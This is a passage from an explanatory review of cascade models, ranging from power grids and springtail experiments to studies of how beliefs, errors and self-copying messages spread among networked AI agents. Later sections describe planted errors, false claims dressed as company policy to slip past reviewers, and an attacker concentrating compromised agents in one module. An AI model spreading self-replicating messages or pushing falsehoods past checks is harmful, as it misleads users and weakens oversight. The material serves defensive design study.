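In the first two rows of the table, the choice of network changes the damage by less than 4%. Halving t_1 would reduce the figure for the tree from 1.375 to 1.167. Making nodes less sensitive to a single failed neighbour may therefore reduce damage more than rewiring the network.

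### Power grids that share load

In a threshold model, a failed node counts toward its neighbours' thresholds but passes no load to them. In a power grid, a failed component's load has to go elsewhere. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht studied this kind of failure in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), using the sandpile model that Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced in 1987.

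Grains of sand, which represent load, fall one at a time on random nodes. A node with k links can hold k − 1 grains. One more grain makes it topple and send one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. The toppled node then has room for load again. A small share of the moving grains (1% in the main simulations) disappears so that the network doesn't fill up.

After many cascades, a node with k links is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1. One arriving grain therefore topples it with probability 1/k, and m grains arriving together topple it with probability m/k, so the response function is linear. A toppled node sends out k grains, so if its neighbours also have k links, it causes one further toppling on average. Apart from the effect of grains that disappear, the network stays at its critical point without tuning. Most cascades are small, a few are very large,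 and the probability of a cascade of size s falls roughly as s^(−3/2).

Brummitt and colleagues simulated two grids of 2,000 nodes. Each node had three links inside its own grid and, with probability p, one link to the other grid. They dropped two million grains and counted how often a cascade caused more than 1,000 topplings in one grid.

Raising p from 0.001 to about 0.075 made these large cascades 70% rarer, and those that started in the same grid 80% rarer. In a network of this size, that increases the number of links between the grids from two to about 150, or 2.4% of all links. Beyond that point, large cascades became more frequent again. The same pattern appeared with other grid sizes and other numbers of internal links, although the best p changed slightly.

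The first links between the grids help because they divert load. A toppling node causes on average 1 − p/4 further topplings in its own grid and p/4 in the other, or 0.981 and 0.019 at p = 0.075. Near the critical point, even this small reduction within a grid makes very long cascades much rarer. The other grid usually absorbs the diverted load, since most cascades are small.

Adding links eventually does harm because load can return more easily from the other grid and cascades that start there can enter. Each new link also raises the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the grids hold more load on average and cascades can grow larger.

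This extra load also enlarges the biggest cascades across the two grids combined, even as each grid's own large cascades become rarer. When Brummitt and colleagues instead replaced links within the grids with links between them, keeping the total number fixed, the largest overall cascades did not grow significantly. Engineers add new lines more often than they move old ones, so the version with added links is more realistic.

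The best number of links also depends on which cascades an owner wants to avoid:

| Topplings in one grid | Value of p at which such cascades are rarest |
|---|---|
| 1 to 51 | 0 |
| 100 to 150 | 0 or 1, with a peak in frequency near 0.05 |
| 400 to 1,500 | About 0.075 |

An owner who isolates a grid to prevent small outages therefore makes large ones more frequent.

When two connected grids are unequal, the number of links between them that best limits large cascades is different for each grid. When nodes had three internal links in one grid and four in the other, the first grid had the fewest large cascades at p of about 0.05 and the second at about 0.3. The grid with more capacity sends larger cascades into its neighbour, by a factor of 5/4 in this example. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that this could lead to an arms race for capacity.

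They also ran the model on two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and only eight links between them. Cascades in one grid were largest with no links to the other, smaller with the real eight, and smaller still with sixteen. More links would therefore seem to help each grid. However, the sandpile ignores the laws of electric current. When a power line fails, its current spreads over many other lines, including some far away, not only to the failed line's neighbours. In a commentary in *Science*, D'Souza describes cascades of rerouted flow as particularly hard to predict, because links have fixed capacities and similar small disturbances can either die out or cause massive failures.

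### Why load and threshold failures call for different wiring

Threshold failure and load shedding differ in ways that matter for modules:

| | Threshold failure | Load shedding |
|---|---|---|
| What a failure sends to each neighbour | Nothing, but the neighbour counts it | One unit of load |
| State of the node afterwards | Failed for good | Working, with room for more load |
| Effect of one more failed neighbour | None until the threshold, then decisive | The same increase of 1/k each time |
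| Effect of one link from a failed module | Can't bring down a node that needs two | Can bring down any node that is near capacity |

In the eight-node network with θ = 0.4, a failure that fills the first group stops at E. Under the load rule, D sends E a grain when D topples, and E then topples with probability 1/3. D can also topple again later and send another grain, so a dense group no longer reliably stops a failure.

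If a threshold failure starts in one module, the other module is safest when no links connect them. Under load shedding, however, a grid with no outside links cannot send its excess load elsewhere, so its owner does best with a few links, far below the 22% at which a threshold cascade needs the fewest seeds.

Brummitt and colleagues contrast their result with models of connectivity failure, in which a node stops working when the node it depends on in the other network fails. In those models, every additional dependency raises the risk of collapse. An operator therefore has to judge which kind of failure is the greater danger before deciding whether to build links. Some networks can face more than one kind. A bank, for example, may have to absorb a neighbour's losses and may also lose its depositors once enough other banks have failed.

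### A disturbance in a network of springtails

Experiments on modular protection are much rarer than models. According to Sales-Pardo (2017), ecologists began to speculate in the 1970s that modular systems contain damage better, but experimental evidence was lacking until Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) tested the idea with living populations in *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact*.

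The researchers worked with the springtail *Folsomia candida*, a tiny soil animal. The springtails lived in patches joined by links along which they could move freely, so each local population depended partly on arrivals from neighbouring patches. The researchers reduced the population of one patch and tracked the others. In highly modular networks, the effect stayed within the disturbed patch's module.

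An earlier conference abstract, *Networks on the workbench* (2014), by Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, gives more details of the design. Each network held hundreds of springtails, which image-recognition software counted before and after the disturbance. To separate the effect of modules from that of distance, Gilarranz and colleagues compared patches the same number of links away from the disturbed one. Patches in the same module as the disturbed patch had fewer animals than patches in other modules. Populations also fluctuated less after the disturbance, and the modular structure limited this effect too.

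Comparing patches at equal distance from the disturbed one matters because patches in the same module are closer to one another on average, so a disturbance that only weakened with distance could look as if modules were protecting patches. Two patches that are both two links from the disturbed patch can still differ in how many routes connect them to it, and a patch in the same module usually has more.

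A depleted patch harms its neighbours by sending them fewer animals, and the loss shrinks as it spreads. A patch can be affected without reaching a threshold, and it takes on no excess load. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that having fewer links between modules reduces the harm that spreads between them. It doesn't test whether a threshold cascade stops at a module's edge, or whether an intermediate share of cross-links is dangerous.

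### What modularity costs when nothing goes wrong

Modularity can reduce populations, because the links that carry a disturbance also carry animals that would refill a sparse patch. In a mathematical model of their system, Gilarranz and colleagues found that more modular networks had smaller total populations when there was no disturbance. Even a small local disturbance was enough for the protection of the other patches to offset this loss.

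The evidence that modularity reduces the number of animals is weaker than the evidence for its protective effect, because it comes from the model. In the experiments described in the 2014 abstract, protection grew with modularity, but the number of animals showed no trend across networks of the same size. The reduction may be real but too small to detect in a few populations that fluctuate widely.

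Whether modularity is worthwhile also depends on how often disturbances occur, because it reduces the population permanently but protects it only during disturbances. Suppose modularity lowers the total population by 2% at all times, and that each disturbance would otherwise remove a further 20% for a month. Modularity then gives a higher average population if disturbances come more often than once every ten months. A designer who divides AI agents into modules faces the same calculation, with lost communication as the permanent drawback.

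Other experiments with the same species suggest a reason for this drawback. *Spread of networked populations is determined by the interplay between dispersal behavior* followed growing populations on lattices, on lattices with 20% of their links rewired at random, and on fully random networks. The network's algebraic connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from its links, predicted how the population spread. It is close to zero when the network has a bottleneck. A strongly modular network has bottlenecks between its modules, so a recovering or expanding population should take longer to cross it.

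Modules protect against a local shock that spreads, but they can do harm when a shock hits everywhere at once. Li and colleagues (2023) exposed springtail populations to simulated droughts and found that good-quality corridors between patches protected them from extinction. A drought affects every patch, so there is no healthy module to shield, and survival depends more on whether animals from the remaining populations can reach the empty patches.

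Tests outside the laboratory agree with the original experiment. *Understanding resilience and stability in complex ecological networks* describes experiments on the spread of algal turfs, low mats of algae that can take over disturbed patches, through networks of marine habitat, including meadows of the seagrass *Posidonia oceanica*. The turfs spread less in modular networks than in random ones, and they were slower to reach other modules. Turfs grow and take over new ground, so this case is closer to a cascade than the springtail experiment, in which the effect of the disturbance faded as it spread.

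Natural habitats are often modular, but this is not evidence that modularity evolved as protection. In *Generic Emergence of Modularity in Spatial Networks*, Gilarranz (2020) showed that modularity appears without design when animals move between habitat fragments that are more closely packed in some places than in others. Experimental evidence also remains limited. *Network topology differentially shapes ecological processes across scales in experimental metacommunities*, an April 2026 preprint on experiments with single-celled organisms in random and scale-free networks, still describes the role of network topology as poorly understood.

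## How beliefs and errors spread among AI agents on networks

A module boundary that stops a threshold cascade can let a simple contagion through, so whether dividing AI agents into modules protects them depends on how each agent responds to its neighbours. In studies of people, researchers usually have to infer this response from records of who adopted what, and they may mistake a mixture of simple contagions for reinforcement. With a language-model agent, they can ask the same question hundreds of times and change only how many of its neighbours have already adopted.

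### One agent and ten peers

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how the number of peers who accept a claim affects whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adopts it. They gave the model a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, told it that k of its ten peers had accepted the forecast and the others had not weighed in, and asked it to answer with one word, adopt or decline. They chose forecasts because the model can't check them against what it knows and has no moral reason to prefer one. For each k from 0 to 10, they calculated the probability of adoption from the scores the model assigns to the two answers, which gives the response function F_m for a node with ten neighbours.

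The curve is S-shaped. A few endorsements have little effect, the chance of adoption then rises steeply, and further endorsements add little. Banerjee and Moghaddas define the threshold as the number of endorsing peers at which the chance reaches 50%. It rises as the claim becomes less plausible, as the thresholds from their two repeat experiments show. One used a different model, Mistral-7B, and the other a different topic, the next day's commute into Boston:

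| | Plausible claim | Borderline claim | Implausible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, temperature | 2.1 peers (22°C) | 5.2 peers (35°C) | 9.9 peers (45°C) |
| Qwen, commute time | 3.3 peers (35 minutes) | 3.6 peers (3 hours) | 7.1 peers (6 hours) |

Dividing these by ten gives thresholds θ between about 0.2 and 1. In a strict threshold model, a claim with θ above one half can't spread far from a few seeds on any network. This limit is only approximate for agents with an S-shaped curve, because they sometimes adopt below their threshold.

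The source of the endorsements mattered as much as the claim. With Qwen, a plausible forecast needed three endorsing peers if they were professional meteorologists and 9.4 if they were known for spreading rumours. The agent's persona, a short description of its character in its instructions, had a stronger effect. Agents with a credulous persona adopted both plausible and implausible claims after a single endorsement, while agents with a sceptical or hardened persona never adopted, even when all ten peers had. Only the trusting persona produced a threshold that changed with plausibility. Changing the persona can therefore make the same model immune, make it follow a threshold or make it respond to a single contact.

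Background beliefs changed the threshold too. A forecast of 22°C needed many more endorsements when the instructions mentioned a heat wave or a cold snap. In Mistral, one sentence about whether the source was usually right shifted the threshold by up to 8.9 peers. Banerjee and Moghaddas suggest that plausibility, source and persona all act through one quantity, how well the claim fits what the agent already believes. They measured thresholds for all 27 combinations of three claims, three sources and three personas. After they subtracted each claim's average, one pattern accounted for 98% of the remaining variation. That is weaker support than it sounds, because a table with three rows can contain at most three such patterns.

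There are two reasons to be careful about the S-shape. First, the trusting persona is told to accept a claim if enough trusted peers do, unless it is clearly false, which is close to a threshold rule. Second, the calculation converts the difference between two scores into a probability with a logistic function, so the curve will be S-shaped if the difference grows steadily with k. A model that samples its answers does behave this way, so the curve is not an artefact, but it may reveal little about how the model weighs its peers.

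### Clustered against random networks

Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on networks with a mean degree of six and made 12% of them believers at the start. The networks were either ring lattices with a clustering coefficient of 0.60 or the same rings with links rewired at random, which lowered the coefficient to 0.20. At each of 15 steps, every undecided agent got a chance to adopt the claim, based on the share of its neighbours who believed it.

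Across 100 runs on each kind of network, an average of 67% of agents ended up believing the claim on the clustered networks and 43% on the random ones. The gap was smaller in the repeats, at 83% against 65% with Mistral and 62% against 48% with commute times. All three differences were statistically significant, but the results of single runs overlapped. If one run of each kind was picked at random, the clustered network had the larger share of believers about 68% of the time in the main experiment and about 60% of the time in the repeats.

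With three or four seeds among 30 agents, an agent with six neighbours has a 10% to 18% chance of having at least two seeds among them, whether the network is a ring or random. The ring's advantage must therefore come from later steps, when new believers on the ring share neighbours with the agents who persuaded them.

The result applies to a narrow range of claims. Banerjee and Moghaddas ran the test with a forecast of 36°C, near the point where the population switches from full to little adoption as claims become less plausible. Near that point, the same claim sometimes convinced nearly all the agents and sometimes very few. Far from it, a claim spreads through both kinds of network or through neither, so network structure doesn't affect how many agents finally adopt it. They note that their agents fall in the region where Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps.

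The network design also leaves some doubt about the cause. The rewiring method keeps the average number of neighbours at six but lets the number vary between agents, whereas every agent on the ring has exactly six. Part of the difference could therefore come from this variation, which Hackett and colleagues removed by using regular networks. The population is also so small that a cascade can cover the ring of 30 agents in about five steps, so the experiment could not show how slowly cascades spread on clustered networks.

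Repeated chances to adopt a claim also make adoption more likely. An agent with a 5% chance of adopting at each step has a 54% chance of adopting within 15 steps, even if none of its neighbours changes. Agents that consider a claim only once would behave more like strict threshold nodes.

### Agreement that outlasts its cause

The models in the earlier sections assume that a node stays active once it activates. Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this by measuring a second curve, the chance that an agent that already believes a claim keeps believing it when k of its ten peers still do. They then added agents that never give up the claim, raised their share of the population in steps from zero to 40%, and lowered it again. The other agents could adopt or abandon the claim at any step.

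As permanent believers were added, the population adopted the claim only once they made up a substantial share of it. When they were then removed, the population stayed at full adoption even after the last of them had gone. The gap between the two paths was widest for the least plausible claim, a forecast of 45°C, where it was nearly four times as large as for a forecast of 22°C. This was because the implausible claim was much harder to establish but almost as easy to keep.

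Permanent activation is therefore a reasonable approximation for these agents once most of their neighbours agree. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a false belief could persist in a group of agents without continued support. The experiment shows this only for a claim that meets no contrary evidence, because the agents learned how many peers still agreed but never received a thermometer reading or an argument against the forecast. A population that can check its claims may correct itself more easily.

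The whole study has other limits. Both models are small by 2026 standards, with about three and seven billion parameters. The agents gave one-word answers without reasoning, and their instructions stated exactly how many peers agreed. An agent at work would have to count the agreeing peers from their messages, and would also read their reasons.

### Does the number or the share of neighbours count?

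The network experiment converted each agent's neighbourhood into ten imaginary peers, so an agent with one believer among six neighbours saw the same text as one with about two believers among ten. This assumes that only the share of active neighbours matters, as in the threshold rule. Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested this assumption and found that it fails, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*.

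Baumann and Starnini instructed Mistral-7B agents to act as social media users trying to maximise engagement. They showed each agent a political post, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of m and k, using 147 values of k up to 155. This took about two million queries for each of four posts.

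An agent with two sharers among ten contacts shared the post at most 1% of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, the share is the same, but the agent shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The share of contacts needed for a 50% chance fell as the number of contacts grew:

| Contacts | Share needed for a 50% chance | Number of sharers this represents |
|---|---|---|
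| 20 | 28% to 34% | 6 to 7 |
| 50 | 18% to 29% | 9 to 14 |
| 152 | 8% to 12% | 12 to 18 |

An agent's threshold for sharing therefore lies between a fixed fraction of its contacts and a fixed number of them. If a fifth of every agent's links lead to another module that is fully active, an agent with 20 contacts has four that are sharing, too few to make it likely to share. An agent with 152 contacts has about 30, roughly twice as many as it needs. The best-connected agents are the easiest to persuade from outside their module, whereas under a pure fraction rule having many contacts makes an agent harder to persuade.

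Whether agents passed on a post after one contact had shared it depended on the post's content. Agents with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post, passed on a post about the right to own a gun 82% of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. In Baumann and Starnini's simulations of 1,000 agents, this difference changed the outcome on a sparse network with a mean degree of two. Following a link in such a network leads to an agent with two further links on average, so by Watts's condition a large cascade requires about half of the agents reached to respond to a single sharer. The gun post nearly met this condition, and about 16 seeds were enough to start a cascade that reached 73% of the agents. The reach of the other posts grew only gradually as the number of seeds rose.

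An agent in these simulations got a new chance to share each time another contact did. After m contacts have shared, the chance that it has shared too is

F_m = 1 − (1 − f_1)(1 − f_2) ··· (1 − f_m)

where f_1 to f_m are the measured chances for each number of sharers. With two sharers, this exceeds the value for simple contagion whenever f_2 is greater than f_1. A post can therefore spread from single contacts and still be a complex contagion, if a second sharer makes the next decision more favourable.

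Baumann and Starnini used this response function in the tree calculation and predicted the cascades in the full simulations, including the number of seeds at which they became global. One of the four posts, and to a lesser extent a second, spread slightly earlier than predicted. The agreement partly results from the simulation's design, in which each agent had no memory and saw only the post, m and k. When the researchers instead averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts, as a share-only model does, the calculation predicted a global cascade from almost no seeds on a network with hubs, whereas the simulated agents needed between 6% and 15% of the network as seeds.

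The mathematics in the earlier sections can therefore work for AI agents if it uses their measured response. The tests covered one model, one set of instructions and four posts, on networks with few triangles and no modules. Applying the mathematics to agents with memories, varied personas or access to one another's arguments would require further measurements.

Seeing a peer make a move can also make an agent less likely to make it. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, let ten agents observe one another's past moves in six games. The agents tended to imitate the observed moves in five games and avoid them in the sixth, where players do best by spreading out. The tree method does not cover the sixth game, where another active neighbour makes a move less likely.

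### How few agents can overturn a convention

Agents also need to agree on conventions, such as which word to use. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) studied this with the naming game in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. In each interaction, two linked agents each choose one of two words. Both gain if the words match and lose a little if they don't. Agents base their choices on their last five interactions. Each agent tries only to match its current partner, yet the whole population usually settles on one word.

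Asking a language model for every choice would be too slow in populations of up to 100,000, so Passaro and colleagues used tables from an earlier study. These give each model's chance of choosing either word after every possible memory. The tables came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, all well behind the strongest models of 2026. The 11 word pairs came from a test of stereotypes, so the models often preferred one word from the start.

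To measure how stable a convention is, they began with 10,000 agents who all used one word and replaced some of them with committed agents, who always use the other. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the population in at least half of the runs. They compared three placements on two networks. On the more uneven network, agents had between 4 and 100 neighbours. On the other, more than four fifths of the agents had four or five. The table gives the median over all models, word pairs and directions of change:

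| Committed agents placed on | Very uneven degrees | Nearly even degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| The least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The share of link ends held by committed agents explains most of this pattern. On the uneven network, the best-connected 2.6% of agents hold about 16% of all link ends, as do the least-connected 35% and a random 16%. On the more even network, all three placements give committed agents about 13% of link ends. The simulation picks a random link for each interaction, so this share determines how often other agents meet committed ones. The comparison is rough because it uses medians over very different cases, but it suggests that hubs have no extra influence beyond their number of links. This matches the earlier result for cascade seeds on the best-connected nodes.

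Thresholds varied widely around the medians. The mean for hubs on the uneven network is 9%, three times the median, because some conventions were very hard to overturn. In 27 cases, at least 95% of the agents had to be committed. But when Llama agents held a convention they disliked, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were sometimes enough to overturn it, a threshold close to zero.

Apart from such cases, the experiment suggests that a new word spreads through reinforcement. An agent bases its choice on five memories, and one meeting with a committed agent changes only one of them. A small minority usually has no lasting effect on the population. Unlike in a threshold cascade, agents can switch back, so a committed minority below the critical share can win over some agents who later return to the old word.

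Randomly placed committed agents usually needed to make up a smaller share of the population to overturn a word on a network than when every agent could meet every other. For Phi-4, the median share needed to overturn the model's preferred word was 13% on a sparse network where each agent had four neighbours, compared with 29% when all could meet. The pattern held in five of the eight combinations of model and direction (for or against the model's preferred word). For Llama, the share needed to overturn the preferred word was higher on the network, at 31% compared with 24% when all could meet.

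Fixed neighbours also let local agreement survive. The sparsest network made consensus up to 12 times slower for one of the models. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before every interaction, so that no agent kept the same neighbours, consensus typically came 14% sooner. They attribute the delay to neighbours who agree with one another and disagree with the rest of the population. Yet fixed neighbours helped Llama agents reach consensus on one word pair, young and old, which they never did when all agents could meet.

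None of these networks had built-in communities, so the pockets of agreement formed without community boundaries to protect them. Real agent populations may be more divided. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) analyzed Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, by linking agents that post in the same forums, and found five communities with a modularity of 0.39. What happens when all the committed agents are in one such community remains untested.

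### Preferences that pass between evaluators

Agents often judge one another's work, and an evaluator's preferences may spread to the agents it judges. Liu (2026) studies this in *Contagion Networks* with three agents built on the same model, DeepSeek-chat. Each agent has weights for five strategies, such as step-by-step or evidence-based reasoning. It answers a task twice, using a different strategy each time, and another agent picks the better answer. The winning strategy's weight then rises by 8%, and the losing strategy's weight falls by 4%. After 20 rounds, Liu measures how far the weights have moved, relative to their original size.

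In a chain, where each agent judges only the next one, the product of the three movements averaged 0.013. Liu concludes that preferences die out along a chain. When all three agents judged one another, their choice of strategies became slightly more concentrated. Liu calls this a cascade and concludes that how the agents are connected determines whether preferences die out or cascade.

The evidence for this is weak. The chain result follows from the way Liu combines the measurements, because multiplying three numbers below one always gives a small product. The measure for the fully connected case counts each agent's influence on itself as one. Liu acknowledges that it therefore exceeds one as soon as any agent influences another in a loop, however slightly. The variety of strategies also changed little. Its entropy, which is about 1.61 when all five strategies are equally likely, fell by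 0.02 on average.

The movement of the weights is measured as a distance, so it includes random drift as well as drift towards the evaluator's taste. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, the weights still moved by 0.134 on average, compared with 0.202 with real evaluators. With six pairs in each group, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

In another control, Liu gave all three evaluators neutral instructions, and the measure of contagion was 1.50, compared with 1.30 when their instructions differed. Liu attributes this to leanings the agents share because they run on the same model. Such agents can drift in the same direction without persuading one another, which is the same problem as with the Twitter hashtags. Over four runs, Liu also found that a vote among three evaluators moved the weights about 69% less than a single evaluator did. The study does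 not show whether preferences need reinforcement to spread, because Liu never varied how many neighbours held them.

### When one contact is enough

Some failures need no reinforcement to spread, because a message that leads an agent to copy it and send it on can pass to the next agent in one conversation. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread this way. In one set of experiments, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea survived only if the receiving agent had written it into its own files. If each meeting passes the idea on with probability p, the number of carriers tends to grow when a carrier meets more than 1/p other agents. This is the condition for simple contagion, with a carrier's meetings in place of its onward links.

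As with other simple contagions, a module boundary with several links across it offers little protection. In a second experiment, with a team of six coding agents, longer paths still limited the spread. When the first carrier could reach only one teammate, the idea usually did not get through that teammate to the others.

The probability p also varied widely. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, newer and more capable models tended to be more resistant, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge that the risk is real but currently limited.

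These experiments show that one contact can be enough, but they don't show whether a second would add to the effect. In the pairwise meetings, each agent met a single carrier, so F_1 is known and F_2 is not. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that continued messages could reinforce the idea in the coding team. A self-copying message may therefore be a complex contagion with a high F_1, which can cross a boundary through one contact and spread faster through several contacts.

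Other groups apply the mathematics of epidemics to similar failures. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes harmful content that spreads between assistants through the files they share, and reports its reproduction number, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects. This number fell below one as uninfected agents became scarce, as usually happens in an epidemic. A few agents caused most of the infections. For a given reproduction number, such unevenness makes an outbreak from a single infected agent less likely.

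*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same approach to unsafe behaviour that passes from one working session to the next. In its simplest form, the reproduction number is the average number of sessions an affected session hands its work to, multiplied by the chance that each one adopts the behaviour. Quarantining or resetting a session lowers the first factor, and resistance after exposure lowers the second.

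It is less clear which of the two kinds of model suits false claims. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, treat an erroneous claim as an infection that agents can pass on and later correct. They find that whether extra links make an early outbreak more likely depends on how agents divide their messages. If every link carries the same amount of traffic, each new link adds another chance of infection. If each agent instead spreads a fixed number of messages over its links, adding links makes each one proportionally less risky, so the total risk stays the same to a first approximation.

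The S-shaped curves of Banerjee and Moghaddas suggest that an infection model is incomplete for such claims. If the chance of adoption after one endorsement is measured, the model can describe the early stage, when almost every exposed agent has heard the claim from only one neighbour. But it would not predict the spread of a claim that fails from one seed and succeeds once several agents in the same group hold it. That case may be the more common one when all the agents in a group read the same faulty document.

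Where an error starts affects how far it spreads under either model. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents built on Gemini 3.5 Flash formed their own links. False statements from peripheral agents often stayed local, while those from central agents spread faster and reached more of the network. Accurate information spread further from central agents too, so removing them to contain errors would also slow corrections.

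## Dividing a population of AI agents into modules

A designer can keep all the influential agents and instead limit which agents exchange messages, by dividing the population into modules with few links between them. The number of links a boundary can have and still contain a fault depends on how the fault spreads. It is about 40 times higher if the fault needs several agreeing peers to spread instead of a single contact. The division can also help a fault spread, because agents in a closed module hear the same claim from most of their peers.

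### An illustration: modules of 100 agents

This illustration uses assumed numbers to show how the mechanism works. Each module has 100 agents, and each agent hears from 20 peers. A share μ of these peers belongs to other modules, so 2,000μ links lead out of each module.

Suppose first that a fault passes along each link with probability 0.1, as a self-copying message might. If all 100 agents in a module carry the fault, they pass it to 2,000μ × 0.1 = 200μ outsiders on average. This average is below one only if μ is below 0.005, which means fewer than ten links leave the module. Even with ten links, the fault gets out about 65% of the time, because the chance that all ten fail to pass it on is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

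This limit is slightly too strict, since a fault that reaches a new module doesn't always spread there. Each affected agent passes the fault to about two others inside its module. By the tree calculation, the first agent to catch it in a new module starts a large outbreak about 80% of the time, and the outbreak reaches about 80% of the module. Including both effects, an affected module produces fewer than one further affected module if μ is below about 0.008, or 16 links per module. Repeated contact lowers the limit by more than these effects raise it. If the fault gets ten independent chances on every link, it passes with probability 65%, and even two links per module are too many.

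Suppose agents adopt the fault only when 40% of their peers, eight out of 20, have done so. In the phase diagram for two communities, a fully affected module then has almost no effect on the other until μ reaches about 0.2, which corresponds to 400 links.

With more modules, each one has less influence on any other. If there are ten modules and cross-links are spread evenly among them, only a ninth of the cross-links of an agent outside the affected module lead to it. By the same calculation, a single affected module can't spread the fault to the others at any μ, although four could if half of all links crossed boundaries. Limiting each agent's cross-links gives firmer protection than limiting the total. If no agent has more than seven peers outside its module, every module is a blocking group, and the fault can't enter from outside.

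These results assume that agents never respond to fewer than eight peers. Real agents have S-shaped adoption curves, so they sometimes respond to fewer. If a single affected peer persuaded an agent just 1% of the time, the 400 links at μ = 0.2 would affect about four agents outside the module. In a second module of 100 agents, those four would be enough to keep a cascade going that was otherwise about to stall.

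The same division helps an attacker who can choose which agents to compromise. The table applies the two-community calculation to 200 agents with a 40% threshold. The numbers are rough because the calculation assumes much larger modules.

| Wiring and placement | Agents the attacker needs | What they bring down |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.1, all in one module | 25 | That module |
| μ just above 0.2, all in one module | 30 | Both modules |
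| No modules, placed at random | 43 | The whole population |

The advantage of concentrating compromised agents in one module grows with the population. An attacker who compromises agents at random needs about 217 of them in a population of 1,000 without modules. If the same population has ten modules and μ is 0.1, 25 compromised agents in one module are still enough to take it over. The rest of the population may be safe, but losing one module can still be serious if it approves payments or reviews code. Concentrating agents doesn't help an attacker whose fault spreads by single contacts, since one compromised agent is usually enough to start an outbreak.

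### Tests on small teams of agents

None of the experiments with AI agents described here varies modularity. The closest evidence comes from small teams of agents, where researchers varied how the agents were linked or where an error started.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teams of agents built with six widely used frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted the agents that came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent relied on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer.

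Xie and colleagues varied where an error started in LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks with a star layout, in which a central agent hands out work and collects the results. An error that started with the central agent reached the whole team, but one that started with a worker reached only 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A worker's error can spread to the other workers only if the central agent accepts it.

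Like the central agent, a gateway agent between two modules can hold back errors from either side, but its own errors reach both. Routing all traffic between modules through one agent reduces the number of cross-links and makes that agent the best target for an attacker.

Xie and colleagues model the spread as simple contagion. In each round, every agent that holds the error has an independent chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and agents drop the error at a rate δ. The model fit the measured curves closely, with β at 0.37 in teams without a centre, 0.67 in stars and 0.92 in chains, and δ never above 0.025. In the illustration, a fully affected module infects fewer than one outsider per round on average only if it has at most two outgoing links at β = 0.37, or one at β = 0.92.

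In a simple chain or star, a worker hears the error from only one other agent, so the close fit doesn't show whether reinforcement from a second agent matters. Xie and colleagues also compared their function only with a similar one that has no threshold.

They derive an early warning from the model: an error tends to grow if β·ρ(A) > δ, where the spectral radius ρ(A) measures how fast activity can multiply along the network's links. This criterion can't detect modules. If every agent has 20 peers, ρ(A) is 20 at every μ, so the warning is the same whether or not the population is divided. The criterion predicts whether an error will start to grow, but not whether the error will leave the module where it began.

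The chance that a link passes on an error also depends on how the error is worded. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim without justification, it usually reached the team's final output in no more than 12% of runs. When they presented it as company policy, it did so in at least 85% of runs in five of the six frameworks. A boundary with few enough links to contain accidental errors may therefore fail against an attacker who words a false claim persuasively.

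### Links also carry corrections

Links between agents spread errors, but agents also use them to check each other's work, so a designer can't just keep cutting links until errors stop. Niu and colleagues model both effects. Each agent has one piece of evidence of its own and one from each neighbour. Every piece is right with probability 65%, and the agent goes with the majority. It needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

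Errors limit how many neighbours each agent can have. An affected agent with k neighbours misleads qτk others on average, where τ is the exposure that each link carries and q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error. In the paper's example, τ is 0.12. If q is 1/3, errors die out with up to 24 neighbours, so networks with 16 to 24 neighbours per agent meet both requirements. If q is 2/3, errors die out only with 12 or fewer, so no network meets both.

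The calculation limits how many neighbours an agent has but not where they are. All 16 could belong to the agent's own module, so by this calculation a population could meet the reliability target with almost no links between modules. However, the calculation assumes that each neighbour's evidence is independent. If a whole module has read the same faulty document, its members' agreement adds no evidence, and only outsiders can supply different evidence. An agent with 16 peers inside the module and four outside would hear 16 wrong answers and four right ones, so the majority would mislead it.

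A boundary that contains a false claim is likely to keep out its correction as well. If agents need 40% of their peers to hold a belief before they adopt it, whether it is true or false, correct beliefs can enter a misled module only when μ is above about 0.2, the same point at which the error could have spread out of it. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that their agents kept a claim even after the agents that had established it were gone, so a correction may need more links than the error did.

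Modules work best when an error needs several contacts to spread and its correction needs only one, which might be true of a claim that any agent can disprove by running a test. At μ = 0.05, the illustration has 100 links out of each module, far fewer than the 400 or so at which a threshold fault gets out. A correction that passes along each link with probability 0.1 would almost certainly cross. Modules work worst when the error is a self-copying message, which can spread through one contact, and agents accept a warning about it only after hearing it from several peers.

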